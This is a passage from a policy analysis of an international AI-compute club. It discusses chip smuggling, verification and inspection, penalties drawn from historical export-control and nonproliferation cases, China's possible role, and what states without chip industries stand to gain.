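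On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of chips for American audits. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 chips, a fifth of what the Emirates alone may import in a year. Nvidia has announced no start date and no consequence for customers who refuse. The tool also relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations.

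Companies also hold the best information on users. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, hardware and payments for billing. A provider could warn the regulator when a customer's total use reaches a set fraction of the training threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia has started asking cloud firms for customer lists before allocating chips to them. These lists give Nvidia an unusually full picture of who uses its chips, but Nvidia also profits from each sale, so a club should have the same records sent to a regulator or an independent auditor.

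Nobody can yet prove to a suspicious foreign government how much compute went into a model. The H100 already counts its operations for debugging, but no working prototype does so in a way that resists tampering by the owner. The Hopper-generation technology for attesting to a workload was built for single processors, while a frontier training run uses thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. A charter written now therefore cannot rely on such metering before the early 2030s.

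The founders can start with less ambitious tools. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could introduce in about a year. The founders can combine several tools to meet the requirement. If inspections have a 25 per cent chance of finding a breach each year and location checks independently have a 20 per cent chance, together they provide the 40 per cent chance required in the example.

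### How many chips escape the controls

The most useful test of current enforcement would be the share of diverted chips that officials catch, but nobody knows how many they miss. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American export control bureau as extremely short of resources. An expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said the bureau had no reliable way to know where chips end up after export.

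The available estimates use different methods and cover different things:

- Smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, by an estimate that Tavenner cites. That is one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.
- Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research group Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).
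- More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*.

The servers in a cluster of 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run around 1.2 million H100s, nearly three times the first estimate, or fewer if some of that power goes to cooling. At $30,000 per chip, the trade gap would be roughly 100,000 chips, but it covers only one route, and trade records can differ for innocent reasons. All these estimates are far above the 5,000 or so chips in the $160 million network that American prosecutors broke up.

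CSET's Jacob Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling were hidden and a million if nine-tenths were. These numbers suggest that detection has been too weak to deter the trade, but the designer should not use any of them as a measure of p in the compliance condition.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Many of the remote rentals were legal before the remote-access rule of November 2026, so the estimate only partly measures violations and also includes computing power that the controls allowed.

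### What the Megaspeed case shows about delay

Singapore-based Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese customers. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

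Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not publish a count for those sites. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against either company as of 11 November.

A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, and sent agents to inspect Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

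Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a less flattering account of the handover from the New York Times, which ties the halt to an intervention by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked the Commerce Department for its records by 1 December. The sequence of events is consistent with either a routine transfer or undue pressure, and the public record does not show which it was.

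Either way, the case took too long. Megaspeed imported an average of almost 4,000 chips a month, so every five months of delay let it import enough for another 20,000-chip cluster. More than two years after officials opened the case, no court has decided whether anyone broke the law. A club that waited for a conviction would keep supplying a suspect in the meantime. The club should instead pause new deliveries as soon as a company fails to account for its chips, and leave the question of guilt for later.

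A random check would have been quick. With 50,000 of 136,000 chips unaccounted for, an inspector who asked to see ten at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Comparing the power that servers need with the power available would help in other cases. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. A supplier could require proof of a power connection before shipping.

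American prosecutors have brought cases elsewhere. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six investigations into smuggled semiconductors under the current administration. The count is evidence of effort, but without a figure for total smuggling it does not show how likely a smuggler is to be charged.

### Matching the checks to the access

Intrusive checks are expensive and expose commercial secrets, so a club should reserve them for members whose misuse could do the most damage. A member's level of access is a better guide to that potential damage than the size of the country.

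| Access | Main concern | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Misuse of an account | Customer identity and the developer's own usage records |
| Rented computing | Barred users, undeclared training | The above, plus a warning when a customer nears the training threshold |
| Owned chips | Resale and diversion | A registry, location checks and random physical inspections |
| Clusters able to train frontier models | A secret training run | The above, plus short-notice inspections and continuous independent auditing |

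Second-tier members would mostly need the checks in the first two rows, which the provider can carry out from its own premises. That is cheaper than sending inspectors and easier for a proud government to accept. Top-tier members would face the checks in all four rows. Members that supply chips should accept the same checks on their own clusters, because inspecting Malaysia while exempting the United States would miss most of the world's computing power.

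Continuous auditing is the only listed measure with a realistic chance of catching a two-week training run. It would require letting an independent team see live usage records at a few dozen very large sites, which no government or company has accepted under an international agreement. Until members accept it, the club can hope to deter diversion and illegal rentals but can promise much less about secret training by a member that already owns a large cluster.

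False alarms limit how far the club can automate its response. If location checks covered 100,000 chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each month, they would produce 100 false alarms every time. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection, and only a failed or refused inspection should affect the member's status.

### Punishing firms or states: Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known scandal shows that national courts can treat a breach too lightly when it harms other countries. From 1982, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers, and CoCom's rules barred their sale to the Soviet Union. The main contract was worth about $17 million.

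A man who had worked on the sale for a trading company reported it to CoCom in December 1985; no inspector had found it. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the affair became public only in March 1987, about five years after the deliveries began. If five years were typical, the yearly chance of detection would be 20 per cent, half the rate required in the first example. The case also suggests that protected channels for whistleblowers, which the signatories of the Paris Call have already promised, might help a club detect violations as much as some of the hardware would.

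Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned in July 1987. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, or roughly a thousandth of the contract price, and gave two employees suspended sentences.

The United States went much further. A 1988 trade law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and shut both parent companies out of US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors.

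CoCom was sensible to keep Japan and Norway as members, because both governments corrected their controls once the facts were known, and expulsion would have released their firms from its export restrictions. It is harder to decide what a club should do when a government accepts a firm's denials too readily.

A firm that breaks the rules should be banned from buying from any member, and its state should be demoted only if it refuses to investigate, protects the offender or takes part itself. If the club punished the state for every breach by one of its firms, governments would have a reason to ignore breaches. Suppose that a state loses 10 units of access if it reports a domestic smuggler, and that if it stays silent it has a 30 per cent chance of being exposed and losing the same amount. The expected loss from silence is only 3, so the state stays silent. If the club removed the penalty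 for reporting but kept the one for exposure after silence, the state would do better to report.

The firm's penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. A fixed fine soon becomes trivial beside a $4.6 billion business. The charter could set the minimum fine at a multiple of the sale's value, so that a lenient domestic court could not cut it to a thousandth of that amount.

### Automatic or voted demotion: China's reactors for Pakistan

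In the other well-known dispute, the members knew about the sales but did nothing. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2004. The group's guidelines barred new reactor sales to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear sites. China said it would finish a second reactor at Chashma under an existing agreement, and the other members accepted this.

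In 2010 China confirmed plans for a third and a fourth reactor at the site, and argued that the earlier agreement also covered them. The United States disagreed and said the sale would need an exception from the group, which China never obtained. The two reactors began supplying power in 2016 and 2017. By then Chinese companies were building two much larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

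The group did not penalize China. Safeguards cover these reactors, and China has never accepted that the sales broke the rules, so other members could tell themselves the harm was limited. The United States had also won an exception for India in 2008, which made a strict reading of the rule awkward to defend. But the main obstacle was that the group decides by consensus and has no penalties that apply automatically.

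In the compliance condition, the probability of detection, p, was 1 because nobody can hide a reactor. The chance of a penalty was close to zero, so better inspections would have changed nothing. A vote without the accused state would remove the formal veto, but members might still hesitate to offend a large trading partner. If that leaves only an even chance of a penalty, the detection rate has to be twice what it would need to be if a penalty were certain.

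Automatic demotion reduces this problem. It suits breaches where the facts are not in dispute, such as when a state misses the deadline to file its register, refuses an inspection, or ships chips that are not on its list of exempt contracts. The member would move down a tier after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, unless a majority voted to stop it. Its friends would then have to defend it openly, whereas under consensus they can protect it just by staying silent.

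People who have heard both sides should decide disputed cases. Deciding whether a company's owner secretly answers to a barred firm requires weighing evidence, and an automatic rule would either miss the connection or punish innocent companies. An independent panel could establish the facts by a deadline and publish them, and the members would then vote only on the penalty. In China's case, such a panel would have examined whether China had disclosed the 2010 reactors in 2004.

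Automatic demotion also binds the suppliers, who must stop selling to the demoted state even when they would prefer to overlook the breach. Some will refuse to join on those terms, so the founders may have to limit automatic demotion to a short list of breaches.

### A list that works: the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, runs the closest existing equivalent to a demotion system. Teams from other countries evaluate each state's laws and how well it enforces them. A state with serious failings usually gets a year to correct them. If it doesn't, the FATF puts it on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, and agrees an action plan with it. The FATF reviews the state's progress three times a year and sends a team to verify it before taking the state off the list.

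The FATF puts the worst cases on a shorter "black list". It asks all countries to apply stricter checks to transactions with those countries, and to take further countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It makes no such request for countries on the grey list, but banks and investors respond to the list anyway.

States do get off the FATF's grey list. South Africa entered it in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete and left in October 2025. The Emirates were on it from March 2022 to February 2024. Pakistan was on it from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks under two plans. South Africa is a member of the FATF, so members can be listed as well as non-members.

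The financial effects look substantial. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Because a listed country may also be losing investors for other reasons, they used a statistical method to select control variables from a large set. The method can't rule out causes missing from the data, and earlier research on listing found mixed results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

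The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 article that listed states criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted states, and she attributes much of this to market pressure. But passing a law is easier than enforcing one, and a state can complete its action plan without catching many criminals.

When the FATF publishes a country's name, thousands of banks decide for themselves that dealing with that country has become riskier. No member has to give up a large sale to punish a neighbour, as it would in a chip embargo. A compute club could achieve some of the same effect. Data centres need loans that take years to repay, and a lender would probably charge more if a published notice warned that the host country might lose its chip supply. Nobody has tested this for chips, though, and it would hardly affect a state that can pay for data centres with its own oil money.

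The FATF has also been more cautious with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not put Russia on either list at the time. The black list also has not ended North Korea's illicit finance, because North Korea is already cut off and has little more to lose.

A compute club should copy the published action plan, giving a demoted state a list of specific tasks, such as opening a named site to inspectors or prosecuting a reseller, with a deadline for each. Once technical staff confirmed that the state had finished, it would return to its old tier after a set period unless the members voted otherwise. Without such a route, a state could expect never to return and would then have no reason to keep obeying the rules that still applied to it, even though the very long T this could produce in the compliance condition might seem to strengthen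 deterrence.

The period before return should not be too short either. A state that completed its tasks in six months would lose only 1 unit at e = 2, so a minimum of two or three years for deliberate breaches seems right. States that made an honest mistake could return as soon as they corrected it.

### Chips already delivered and the terms of exit

North Korea's departure from the NPT shows what can happen when a state leaves a treaty and keeps its equipment and materials. North Korea joined in December 1985. In early 1993, inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium and asked to see two more sites. It announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision in June, one day before the treaty's three-month notice period ended.

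Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in the country under international seal. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

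The IAEA's board referred North Korea's case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but in April the Council only expressed concern. North Korea said it had reprocessed the fuel rods, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council adopted sanctions five days later, more than three and a half years after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other parties never formally agreed on whether it had left the treaty.

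Chips lose their usefulness faster than plutonium does, so a compute club can rely more than the IAEA could on a departing state's stockpile becoming obsolete. But a departing state with several large clusters might need only a few months to train a dangerous model, and nobody would be inspecting it during that time.

Recovering chips already delivered is harder than stopping the next delivery. The supplier could lease the chips and keep legal ownership. Commercial contracts already allow something similar. Faisal reports that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre meant for them runs late. Such terms work against a company whose home courts will enforce them, but not against a government that has decided to keep the chips. Remote off-switches would be more effective, but they still need research, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that many states would refuse to let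 foreigners control them.

A deposit would be simpler. If each top-tier member paid a sum worth 4 units into a joint fund and forfeited it for a deliberate breach, the penalty in the first example would rise from 10 to 14, and the required chance of detection would fall from 40 to 29 per cent. The club would already hold the money, so it wouldn't need the offender's cooperation to collect it. Poor states could not afford a large deposit, but they would mostly receive services and would have no large stock of chips to forfeit.

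Leaving a demoted state's existing chips in place and continuing to inspect them is usually better than demanding them back at once. A state that faced such a demand would have little left to lose and might expel the inspectors, as North Korea did after its fuel shipments stopped. The club could instead freeze the size of the state's clusters and stop servicing any site that refuses an inspection, while continuing to supply hosted models. It could still expel the state as a further penalty.

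The charter should settle what a leaver owes before anyone wants to leave. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state which withdraws from the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed as a party. It also encouraged suppliers to require, as a condition of sale, a right to reclaim nuclear goods if the buyer left. For a compute club, the equivalent terms might be:

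- A year's notice, which starts again if the state suspends its withdrawal, so that nobody can bank unused notice.
- No large deliveries from the day the state gives notice.
- Inspection and a ban on resale for as long as the chips remain in use at large sites, whether or not the state is still a member.
- A choice between selling the chips back at their current value and keeping them under inspection.
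- Return of the deposit only after a final inspection and the end of any open investigation.

These terms bind a government that wants to trade with the members again, and they give the members an agreed basis for joint sanctions against one that does not. They also need an exception for a state whose suppliers broke their promises first. A member that leaves because promised chips never arrived should get its deposit back and keep only the duties attached to the chips it did receive.

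## Deciding where China and states without chip industries belong

China may never sign any agreement with the club, although it has some of the world's most capable AI developers and a growing chip industry. Most other states have neither. In the 2024 count cited earlier, only 30 countries hosted public cloud sites with graphics processors, which leaves more than 160 without one. China could defeat the club's purpose by developing dangerous systems without following any common rules. States with neither could weaken the club by offering land, electricity and minerals to whichever partners demand the least in return.

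### China outside, as the club's target

People who want to use the club against China believe that a Chinese lead in AI is itself the main danger. They also assume that withholding chips slows China by a useful amount, and that Beijing would break any safety promise that others could not check.

The United States came close to this position in August 2026. The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of its June statement on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned the signatories that they would probably lose their place in the American coalition if they signed up to China's rival framework.

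The main objection to excluding China is that its frontier developers would not be bound by the club's rules. Even if every member had licensed large training runs and tested models before release, Zhipu AI could still have published GLM-5.3, which is good at cyberattacks, and anyone in a member state could have downloaded it.

Exclusion also gives China a reason to make the chips it cannot buy. American controls were helping Chinese chipmakers grow and eroding Nvidia's position in China, according to Associated Press reporting from June cited in Zhang (2026), *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (roughly, "The San Francisco Declaration cannot stop open AI cooperation").

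But Beijing now limits purchases even when Washington allows them. At a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference, a journalist cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). The spokesman referred the question to other authorities. If the figure is right, officials were holding back more chips than the number of comparable chips China was forecast to make in all of 2026. Export controls may have strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency, but that drive has continued since they were relaxed.

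China has few chips to spare today, so backfilling is a later risk. Once it has a surplus, it could supply chips to the states that the club has refused and not ask for a register of data centres in return.

Defenders of exclusion can reply that China would have built its own chips anyway, and that a lead gives careful developers time to test their systems. The Hong Kong report makes the first claim more plausible. The second depends on how the leading developers use that time. The best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in December 2026, and the White House Accord does not require any company to slow down while it is ahead.

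Suppose, for illustration, that the members' AI systems pose 60 units of risk and China's pose 30. A club without China adopts a strict rule that halves its members' risk, removing 30 units. A club with China has to compromise on a weaker rule, but that rule applies to all 90 units. The two clubs remove the same amount of risk if the weaker rule cuts risk by a third, which makes it two-thirds as effective per unit of risk covered. This break-even point changes if excluding China makes its systems safer or more dangerous.

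| Effect of exclusion on China's 30 units | Risk removed without China | Share of the rule's strength that must survive China's entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 67 per cent |
| A quarter less, because China develops AI more slowly | 37.5 | 83 per cent |
| A quarter more, because China takes less care | 22.5 | 50 per cent |

People who think chip controls slow China down safely should therefore support admitting China to the club only if the rules stay nearly as strict, while those who think the controls push it into a reckless race should accept rules half as strict. The events of 2025 and 2026 do not settle which view is right, because nobody can observe how careful Chinese developers would have been with a steady supply of American chips.

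### China inside, as a co-founder

Supporters of the opposite position believe that an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever country's system caused it. They also argue that only the United States and China together could enforce limits worldwide, and that verification can replace trust.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, developed this position into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter than any compute club. It aims to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make such AI safe.

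The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Nobody could start a training run above, for example, 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as factories produced them.

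Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster larger than about 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because these would let developers get more from the training that remained legal.

Other states that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls, and members could use sanctions, visa bans and eventually stronger measures against a dangerous project. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next country caught up. They also describe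 how to move in stages from present conditions to the full agreement.

Including China could defeat the safety aim through vetoes. With only two members on the council, either could presumably block a decision. A broader club has a milder version of this problem. If China joined the four suppliers in the earlier voting example, changing the control list would require support from four of the five, so China could block a change with one ally. It could block amendments to the voting rules by itself, because those require every supplier's support. The MIRI researchers argue that an agreement adapts faster when few governments have to consent to changes. That is true while the two powers want the same thing, but Russia's conduct in Wassenaar shows the risk of giving members a veto when their aims differ.

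Leakage is another risk, since a member learns how others protect their systems and may receive chips and model weights. This objection is weaker for chips now that Washington has agreed to license H200 sales to China without asking Beijing to regulate its developers. Supplying chips in return for safety duties would be an improvement. The objection is still strong for chipmaking equipment and model weights, but a co-founder needs neither. The MIRI draft relies mainly on limits that both powers accept and does not depend on transfers between them.

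Verification is harder to fix. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. A low threshold keeps models weaker, but it also lets a cheater finish a banned run sooner. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips without waiting for tamper-resistant meters. It also supports independent checks by the two governments' intelligence services. The limits on research would be more difficult to check. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for this, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But an engineer who exposed a secret state project would take a serious personal risk, probably a greater one in China than in the United States.

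The proposal also gets weaker with time, as its text acknowledges. If the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations in November 2026 could match the performance of a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier.

Politics is the more immediate obstacle. The researchers saw no political will for their agreement in 2025, and there was little sign of it a year later. Presidents Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk among the subjects of their declaration, but not AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders announced no arms-control commitments. China has long resisted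 formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

Beijing could make the same argument about compute, because the United States has received about seven times as much of the world's new AI computing power as China since 2022. But the United States would give up more under a low limit on training, because it has the larger advantage. The features of the MIRI draft that might attract Beijing are therefore likely to put off Washington.

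A council of two would also be awkward for Chinese diplomacy. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, a journalist asks whether regular three-power meetings could weaken existing multilateral bodies. Guo replies that China regards all countries as equal, whatever their size.

### China outside at first, with a stated path in

A club could also start without China and publish the conditions China would have to meet to join. This position assumes that the founders can agree on strict rules more easily without a rival in the negotiations, and that the prospect of joining would influence Beijing.

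The best precedent for the second assumption is India, which accepted inspections in return for nuclear trade. But India wanted reactors, and China is turning chips away, so offering more chips is unlikely to persuade China to accept burdensome duties. It might place more value on other benefits, such as limits on American training runs that Chinese experts could verify, early warning of dangerous incidents, and a vote on rules that affect its firms.

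Beijing could reasonably object that its rivals would write the rules and then judge whether it had obeyed them. Its application to the Missile Technology Control Regime has been pending since 2004, so it also has reason to doubt that a path to membership would end in admission. The founders can partly address these concerns by committing to publish criteria that do not depend on alliances, have technical staff assess compliance, hold a vote by a fixed date and invite Chinese comments on the rules before adopting them. They would still have the advantage of having written the first draft.

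Starting without China is the best of the three positions for now, mainly because the club can admit China later but may be unable to remove it once it has a veto. Chinese developers would owe no duties in the meantime, so the founders should seek a separate, narrow agreement with China from the start, covering alerts about serious incidents and tests of open-weight models before release. Neither duty requires the club to supply chips, and a few years of compliance could count towards admission.

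### The organisation that China promotes

China proposed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with countries across Africa and Asia. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

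*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's planned design with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents. It found no other established organisation that admits any sovereign state, sets no test of political values and puts development first. The researchers scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored WAICO on its founders' stated plans, so the result reflects what China has advertised and can't show what the organisation will do.

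The organisation has not yet done much. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth as many as the United Nations has. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement and was still working to get the organisation running. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Foreign Ministry, describes the organisation's aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but mentions no duty to license developers or test models.

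Poorer states can join WAICO as founders, whereas a compute club would probably place them in a low tier. China also announced practical help alongside WAICO's launch. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If 100 countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. The list includes no chips or computing power. A compute club could supply much more of both, but it would ask for more in return.

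States don't seem to think that joining one side rules out joining the other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) lists Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement. Zhang cites a September report by the think tank CSIS that found many middle-ranking countries take part in several AI bodies without choosing between them.

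Siding with the United States has not guaranteed better access to chips. The same American licensing rule covers Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO. A compute club should let its members belong to WAICO too, as long as they follow its rules on resale and remote access. Requiring members to stay out of WAICO would not improve safety, and the club would lose states whose data centres it wants to inspect.

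### Chinese objections to Pax Silica

Chinese officials and state media have made several distinct complaints, and a designer shouldn't treat them all as propaganda. Zhang, in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, argues that the San Francisco Declaration labels firms by political camp and attaches political conditions to ordinary trade. Zhang also argues that pushing China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow the development of new technology, and deprive companies in the member countries of a large market. Finally, Zhang objects to a few countries deciding who can take part in governing AI.

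Zhang overstates the declaration's effect. The same article quotes a Spanish research institute's view that the first Pax Silica declaration was a non-binding political signal, not a new set of policies. If so, it could hardly have split the supply chain by itself. The claim about lost markets is partly right, but Beijing itself is keeping Nvidia's chips out. Zhang also writes that China will not hand others the initiative in key technologies, which suggests China would want its own suppliers whatever the United States did.

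Chinese officials object more specifically that the new licensing rule is economic coercion and an abuse of export controls that interferes with trade between China and third countries (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026). European governments made a similar complaint about American jurisdiction in 1982. A club could partly address this objection by applying the same limits on remote access to every supplier and basing those limits on what a customer does with the chips as well as where it is headquartered.

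### What states without chips can gain and refuse

Joining a club can let a state with no chip industry rent computing power it could not afford to build, use models that their developers do not publish, and take part in decisions about the rules. In return, such states can offer members minerals for chipmaking, power and land for data centres, and votes in other organisations for AI rules that members want adopted worldwide.

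The Philippines has begun to use these assets to its advantage. It joined Pax Silica on 16 April 2026, and the State Department announced the coalition's first infrastructure project the same day, a 16.2-square-kilometre zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* reports projections, given at a Senate hearing, of about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, as well as transfers of chipmaking technology. It adds that the United States and its allies would have a stronger reason to protect shipping near the Philippines, which has a territorial dispute with China.

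These projections should be treated with caution. The $250 million that the State Department intended for a Pax Silica fund is less than 0.5 per cent of the $70 billion, so nearly all the money would have to come from elsewhere. The projected gains do not include computing power or access to models. The Philippines also has limited influence over the coalition's direction because it was not one of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration.

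The public can reject a project even after the government has agreed to it. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against the planned zone, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). A club that relies on foreign sites should expect such resistance and would be wise to publish the terms and consult local people before committing chips to a site.

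A state's threat to refuse gives it more leverage when the other side's next-best alternative is worse. Suppose a site in the Philippines is worth 100 units to investors and a similar site in another country is worth 95. The Philippines can demand at most 5 units before the investors move. If the two countries agreed to ask for the same terms, and the next-best site were worth only 60, each could demand up to 35. Minerals may give a state more leverage than land, because China has a near-monopoly on refining rare earths and the coalition badly wants other sources. But a state that can sell minerals to both sides may lose its Chinese customers if it commits to the coalition.

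States without chip industries should therefore negotiate jointly where they can, and secure their computing allocation before they commit a site or a mine. The club should not relax its safety rules in exchange for minerals. If a state exports nickel but lets barred companies rent its data centres, it should get a good price for the nickel but should not move to a higher tier.

### Whether tiers entrench a hierarchy

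The main objection to tiers is that they turn today's unequal supply of chips into a permanent ranking of states. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and that every nation needs a seat at the table (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The objection is about more than status, because states in the lower tiers would bear the consequences of an AI catastrophe while the top tier made most of the decisions about preventing one.

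A designer can fairly answer that the hierarchy already exists. The United States alone decides who may buy most advanced chips, and it changes the terms at short notice. A charter with published criteria and notice periods would give weaker states more protection than they have now. But the club's no-undercut rule would stop these states from playing one supplier off against another, as they currently can, and the members owe them something for that loss.

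Benefit sharing is one way to compensate states without chip industries. If the United States gave up 2 per cent of its share of new computing power, this would free about 1.4 per cent of the world total. That would raise the amount going to all countries other than the United States and China by 8 per cent, and by far more for the poorest if the club reserved it for them. The club should provide this as rented computing rather than chips, which would do little for a country without enough electricity, and should train people to use it. It should also publish the amounts several years ahead, because sharing would increase dependence rather than reduce it if donors could cut the benefit whenever a recipient voted against them.

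The other answer is open criteria, which let any state move up a tier by changing its laws and conduct. They are better than a test of alliance, but poorer states would find them harder to meet. Norway could set up an office to inspect data centres within its ordinary budget, while Sierra Leone might have to take the money from hospitals or schools. The club should pay for inspectors and legal advice in states that cannot afford them, or let those states use the club's staff, as Trager and colleagues proposed for weak regulators.

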